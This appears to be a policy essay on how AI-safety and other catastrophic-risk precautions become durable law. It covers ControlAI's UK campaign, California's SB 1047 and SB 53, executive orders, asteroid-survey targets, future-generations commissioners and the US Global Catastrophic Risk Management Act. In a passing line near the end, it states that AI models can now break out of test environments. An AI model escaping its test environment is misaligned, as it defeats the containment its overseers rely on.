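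In September ControlAI tested its support with a harder request, a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK, with criminal penalties. The group drafted the bill, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government refused. Bills from individual members very rarely become law without the government's help, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out. Two months later, a Welsh MP secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Such a debate puts the subject on the record but does not oblige ministers to act.

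lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it had gathered names unusually fast. The comparison also shows how little the number of names predicts. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign got 412 MPs, or 64 percent of them, to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Signing that kind of motion costs an MP almost nothing. But the campaign also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs. A later campaign, Zero Hour, won the support of 246 parliamentarians for a stronger climate and nature bill. When the bill came up in the Commons in January 2025, the government's side voted to put off the debate, which in practice killed it.

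lgonza found at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters over roughly the same period as ControlAI's campaign, and about one with ControlAI. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, so these meetings don't prove improper influence. But ControlAI's supporters are mostly backbenchers, and ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time.

In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), ControlAI credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in Canada. Some of these might have happened anyway, since AI was in the news throughout. ControlAI could better measure its effect by choosing at random which lawmakers to approach first, then comparing what those lawmakers did in parliament over the following months with what was done by lawmakers it had not yet approached.

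### Allies in both parties and staff inside government

An advocate whose political allies all belong to one party can lose most of them in a single election. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of British MPs, had more than 130 members at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. By contrast, the Climate Change Act had support from all the main parties. The Conservatives kept it when they replaced Labour in 2010 and strengthened its target in 2019.

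Allies also help before a bill passes. Green-Lowe found that congressional offices often asked what other groups thought of CAIP's proposals, because they did not want to spend time on a bill that would fail. CAIP therefore kept in touch with companies, open-source developers and the music industry, including some that disagreed with it. An advocate who can accurately report an opponent's objections saves an office the work of finding them out.

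The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission was in an even better position, because sitting members of Congress from both parties served on it. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* recounts that the commission published more than 80 recommendations about nine months before investigators discovered the SolarWinds hack, a large intrusion into American government and company networks. A 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks drew heavily on the commission's work. Over five years, the government carried out about 80 percent of the recommendations.

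The commission is an encouraging example for people inside government, but less so for outsiders. As gabsherm notes, the 2008 bank rescue and the Patriot Act also grew out of proposals and relationships within government. When the commission began its work, cybersecurity already had agencies, budgets and many past attacks, whereas an advocate for rules on superintelligence has to explain the danger first.

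Outsiders can narrow this gap by helping people who understand the subject get jobs in government. Since 1973 American scientific societies have paid scientists to spend a year working for Congress. More recent fellowships do the same for specialists in AI and biotechnology. A knowledgeable aide can notice a warning that a busy legislator would miss and judge whether a company's objection to a bill is sound.

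The practice can damage trust. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI risk, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that a wealthy donor was steering Congress towards extreme dangers and away from present ones. The fellows' offices still made their own decisions, but a legislator who learns late who paid an aide may doubt the aide's advice. Aides also leave, and if the only person in an office who understands a risk departs after two years, the next one has to start again unless the knowledge has become part of a law or an agency's routine.

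### From SB 1047 to SB 53

A vetoed bill can still lead to a law if its sponsor keeps working, as happened in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then set up a group of experts to advise on rules for advanced AI, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) recounts. The group recommended more openness about safety, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, included much of this advice in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

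| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |
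| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they do. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists its main duties: publishing the framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting serious incidents. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law omits the "kill switch" and third-party audits found in earlier proposals.

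A company can therefore comply with SB 53 by writing a weak framework and following it. The fines are also small. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed $100 million for a model whose computing cost $1 billion. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of revenue. But because SB 53 makes companies publish their promises, employees, journalists and later legislators can check whether they keep them.

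Support also fell as the bill grew. The state Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 and the final one 29 to 8, according to the Assembly committee and LegiScan's *CA SB53*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across American states, where the strictest AI bills have failed and modest ones close to existing company practice have become law. This might mean legislators prefer sensible rules, or that companies can block any rule that would make them change.

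A modest law can lead to a stronger one, but it can also become a limit. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress put California's SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from making their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as "reverse federalism". The proposal would extend California's rules to the whole country but prevent California from adding the audits it gave up in 2025. An advocate who accepts a weak bill as a first step should check whether it leaves later legislators free to strengthen it.

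### The pandemic playbook and the asteroid survey

In 2016 the staff of the US National Security Council, who coordinate security policy for the president, wrote a 69-page playbook for the early stages of an epidemic. They had learned from the 2014 Ebola outbreak how much time a government can lose deciding who should do what. For each stage, the playbook listed the questions to ask, the decisions to make and the agencies responsible. One question was whether health workers had enough protective equipment. The playbook also listed new coronaviruses among the dangers.

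The playbook had no legal force and no budget. Officials told the incoming Trump administration about it in 2017, but the new team did not adopt it as policy. In 2018 the White House merged the council's office for global health security into another one, so fewer people were responsible for keeping track of the playbook's advice. When Politico published it in March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, an official replied that it was dated and that later plans had replaced it.

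Nobody can know how many lives the playbook would have saved. It could not have supplied masks that the national stockpile didn't have, and a government can follow a checklist badly. Even so, the officials who wrote it had done what preparedness experts usually recommend, but their successors could ignore it without giving a reason.

Congress dealt with asteroids differently, by giving an agency a numerical target and a deadline. In July 1994, fragments of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. Members of Congress were already asking what NASA was doing about similar threats to the Earth. In 1998, NASA agreed to find, within ten years, 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, any of which could cause a global catastrophe if it hit the Earth. NASA had passed the target by 2011, at most about three years late.

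In December 2005 Congress passed a law telling NASA to find, within 15 years, 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide, which are large enough to devastate a region. NASA replied in 2007 that it could not afford a new programme. Astronomers had found about 40 percent by the deadline at the end of 2020, and somewhat less than half five years later. At that pace, roughly one percentage point a year, they would not reach 90 percent until about 2070. NASA is therefore building a space telescope, which it plans to launch in 2027 or 2028. It expects to reach the target within about a decade of the telescope starting work.

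NASA missed the second target, but the target still had more effect than the playbook. It stayed in law through four changes of president. The law could not make a later Congress fund the search, but every year it made NASA's shortfall plain, and advocates used the shortfall to argue for money. NASA's spending on the search grew from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014.

Asteroids are an unusually easy case for a numerical target. Astronomers can estimate how many exist and count the ones they have found, and no industry profits from leaving them undiscovered. AI has no comparable count. Congress could require independent testing of 90 percent of the most powerful models before release, but companies might then meet the target with easy tests. Even so, a law with a number, a deadline and a named agency would be harder to neglect quietly than a general instruction to promote safety.

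### Executive orders and statutes

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, imposed some equally specific duties. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule for these reports in September 2024, but had not completed it when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

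Green-Lowe uses the order to explain why CAIP concentrated on Congress. The next president can cancel an executive order in a day, whereas Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. Federal agencies did keep the chief AI officers the order had required, who were useful to a new administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI faster. The requirements that limited companies had less support in that administration.

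A statute does not guarantee that an advisory body will keep working either, because officials can still leave its seats empty or not call its meetings. gabsherm mentions two bodies that have stopped working. One, a board that reviewed major cyberattacks, was created by executive order, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in the middle of an investigation. The other, a national committee on AI, was created by a 2020 law and has gone dormant.

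An executive order may still be the better choice when danger is close. Suppose advocates have a 60 percent chance of getting an order that lasts three years, or a 10 percent chance of getting a statute that lasts 20. On average, the order provides 1.8 years of protection and the statute 2 years, which is nearly the same. But if the worst danger is likely to come within three years, the order is much more valuable. Advocates can also ask for an order first and use the experience to draft a statute, as long as the order does not convince Congress that no further action is needed.

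### Speaking for future people in Wales, Finland and Israel

Some countries have created offices to represent future generations. Nathan and Hyams describe the main reasoning behind these offices as partly psychological: people tend to misjudge unlikely but very harmful events, so an institution should remind them of these risks. The three bodies below show how much power a government will give to someone who speaks for future generations, though none was designed mainly to prevent extinction.

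In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner, who serves for seven years. The commissioner can review how a body makes decisions and recommend changes. The body must publish a response, and must follow the recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to deal with the matter. These exceptions give bodies a great deal of room to refuse. In 2019 a court also refused to let campaigners use the law to challenge a school closure, because it considered the law's duties too general for a judge to enforce.

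The commissioner's best-known success is the cancellation of a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed the road, and in 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it even though a planning inspector had supported it. He cited the cost as well as environmental damage, so he might have cancelled it without her objections, but they probably made the decision easier for him to defend.

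Finland's Committee for the Future is part of its parliament. It began as a temporary committee in 1993, during a severe recession, and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs from the governing and opposition parties. Once in each parliamentary term, the government must produce a report on a long-term subject, and the committee replies to it. Ministers do not have to act on the reply. Other committees can ask for its opinion, but it does not normally handle bills. The committee has given politicians of all parties a regular reason to discuss distant problems with experts, though it is hard to name a law that would not exist without it.

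Israel gave its commissioner more influence over legislation. A 2001 law created a Commission for Future Generations in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, led it. He could demand information from government bodies and give opinions on bills in areas such as health, education and the environment. He could also ask for enough time to prepare an opinion, which could hold up a bill. By his own account, the possible delay made legislators more willing to negotiate with him.

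Legislators came to resent the interference and the cost. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and in 2010 it abolished the post. Hungary's parliamentary commissioner for future generations, who also had significant powers, lost independent status in 2012 after a change of government.

These few cases suggest that a body able to obstruct politicians makes enemies who can abolish it. A body that only advises is more likely to survive, but politicians can ignore it more easily. The Finnish arrangement may have lasted partly because politicians run it themselves. For AI, an advisory body could keep the subject under discussion between crises, but it would be a poor substitute for a regulator with the power to block a dangerous model. Such a regulator would need powerful supporters, perhaps including companies that want their competitors to follow the same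 rules.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The US Congress has instructed the executive branch to study catastrophic risks. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, proposed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022. It became law that December as part of the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes, so it did not need the separate vote on which most small bills fail.

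The act requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years, including the risk of human extinction. They must cover pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies, and report within a year and every ten years after that. The government must also plan how to supply people with basics such as food, water and medical care after a disaster, and then practise the plan.

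The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, wrote the first assessment, which came out in October 2024, about ten months late. The assessment judged that the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were growing or could grow in the coming decade. The act had made the government consider extinction as part of its ordinary business, which should help officials who fear looking eccentric when they raise the subject. But the act does not oblige anyone to reduce those risks. Its plans mostly concern what to do after a disaster, and officials face no penalty for missing a deadline.

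The ten-year cycle is also far too slow for AI. The first report came out before models could break out of test environments, and the law does not require another until the 2030s. A later Congress could easily fix this by asking for an update on AI every year and requiring the president to accept or reject each recommendation in writing. The president could still reject all of them, but would have to do so publicly.

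### Whether voters may bind their successors

Every measure that protects a precaution from the next government also limits what the next voters can do. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should therefore expire after 19 years. If a majority in 2026 follows mistaken expert advice and makes an AI rule hard to repeal, a majority in 2036 may have to live with a rule it considers foolish. Unelected commissioners who represent future generations are also a problem, because people who are not yet born cannot correct a commissioner who misrepresents them.

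Madison replied that one generation also leaves benefits to the next, and that laws which kept expiring would create uncertainty and conflict. One argument for precaution is that inaction can bind later voters too. They can repeal a safety law, but they can't reverse an extinction or make a technology secret again once thieves have published its details. A commissioner who can only advise takes no decision away from voters. It also seems safe to assume that most people in 2126 would want to have had a chance to live, even though nobody knows what they will think about taxes or motorways.

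This reply justifies some protection for precautions, but only if the danger is real. If the warning was false, the rule cost later voters money without preserving anyone's choices. An ordinary law is also harder to repeal than it looks. In the US Senate, 41 votes are usually enough to block repeal, so a rule can survive for years after most senators have come to oppose it.

Legislators can meet part of the objection by setting a date for review. An expiry date is a crude way to do this because the rule's opponents win if Congress does nothing, which often happens when it is busy. For a serious risk, it would be better to keep the rule in force but require a new assessment and a vote every few years. The members of the Montreal Protocol used its scientific reviews to tighten their limits, and could have relaxed them if the evidence had supported doing so.
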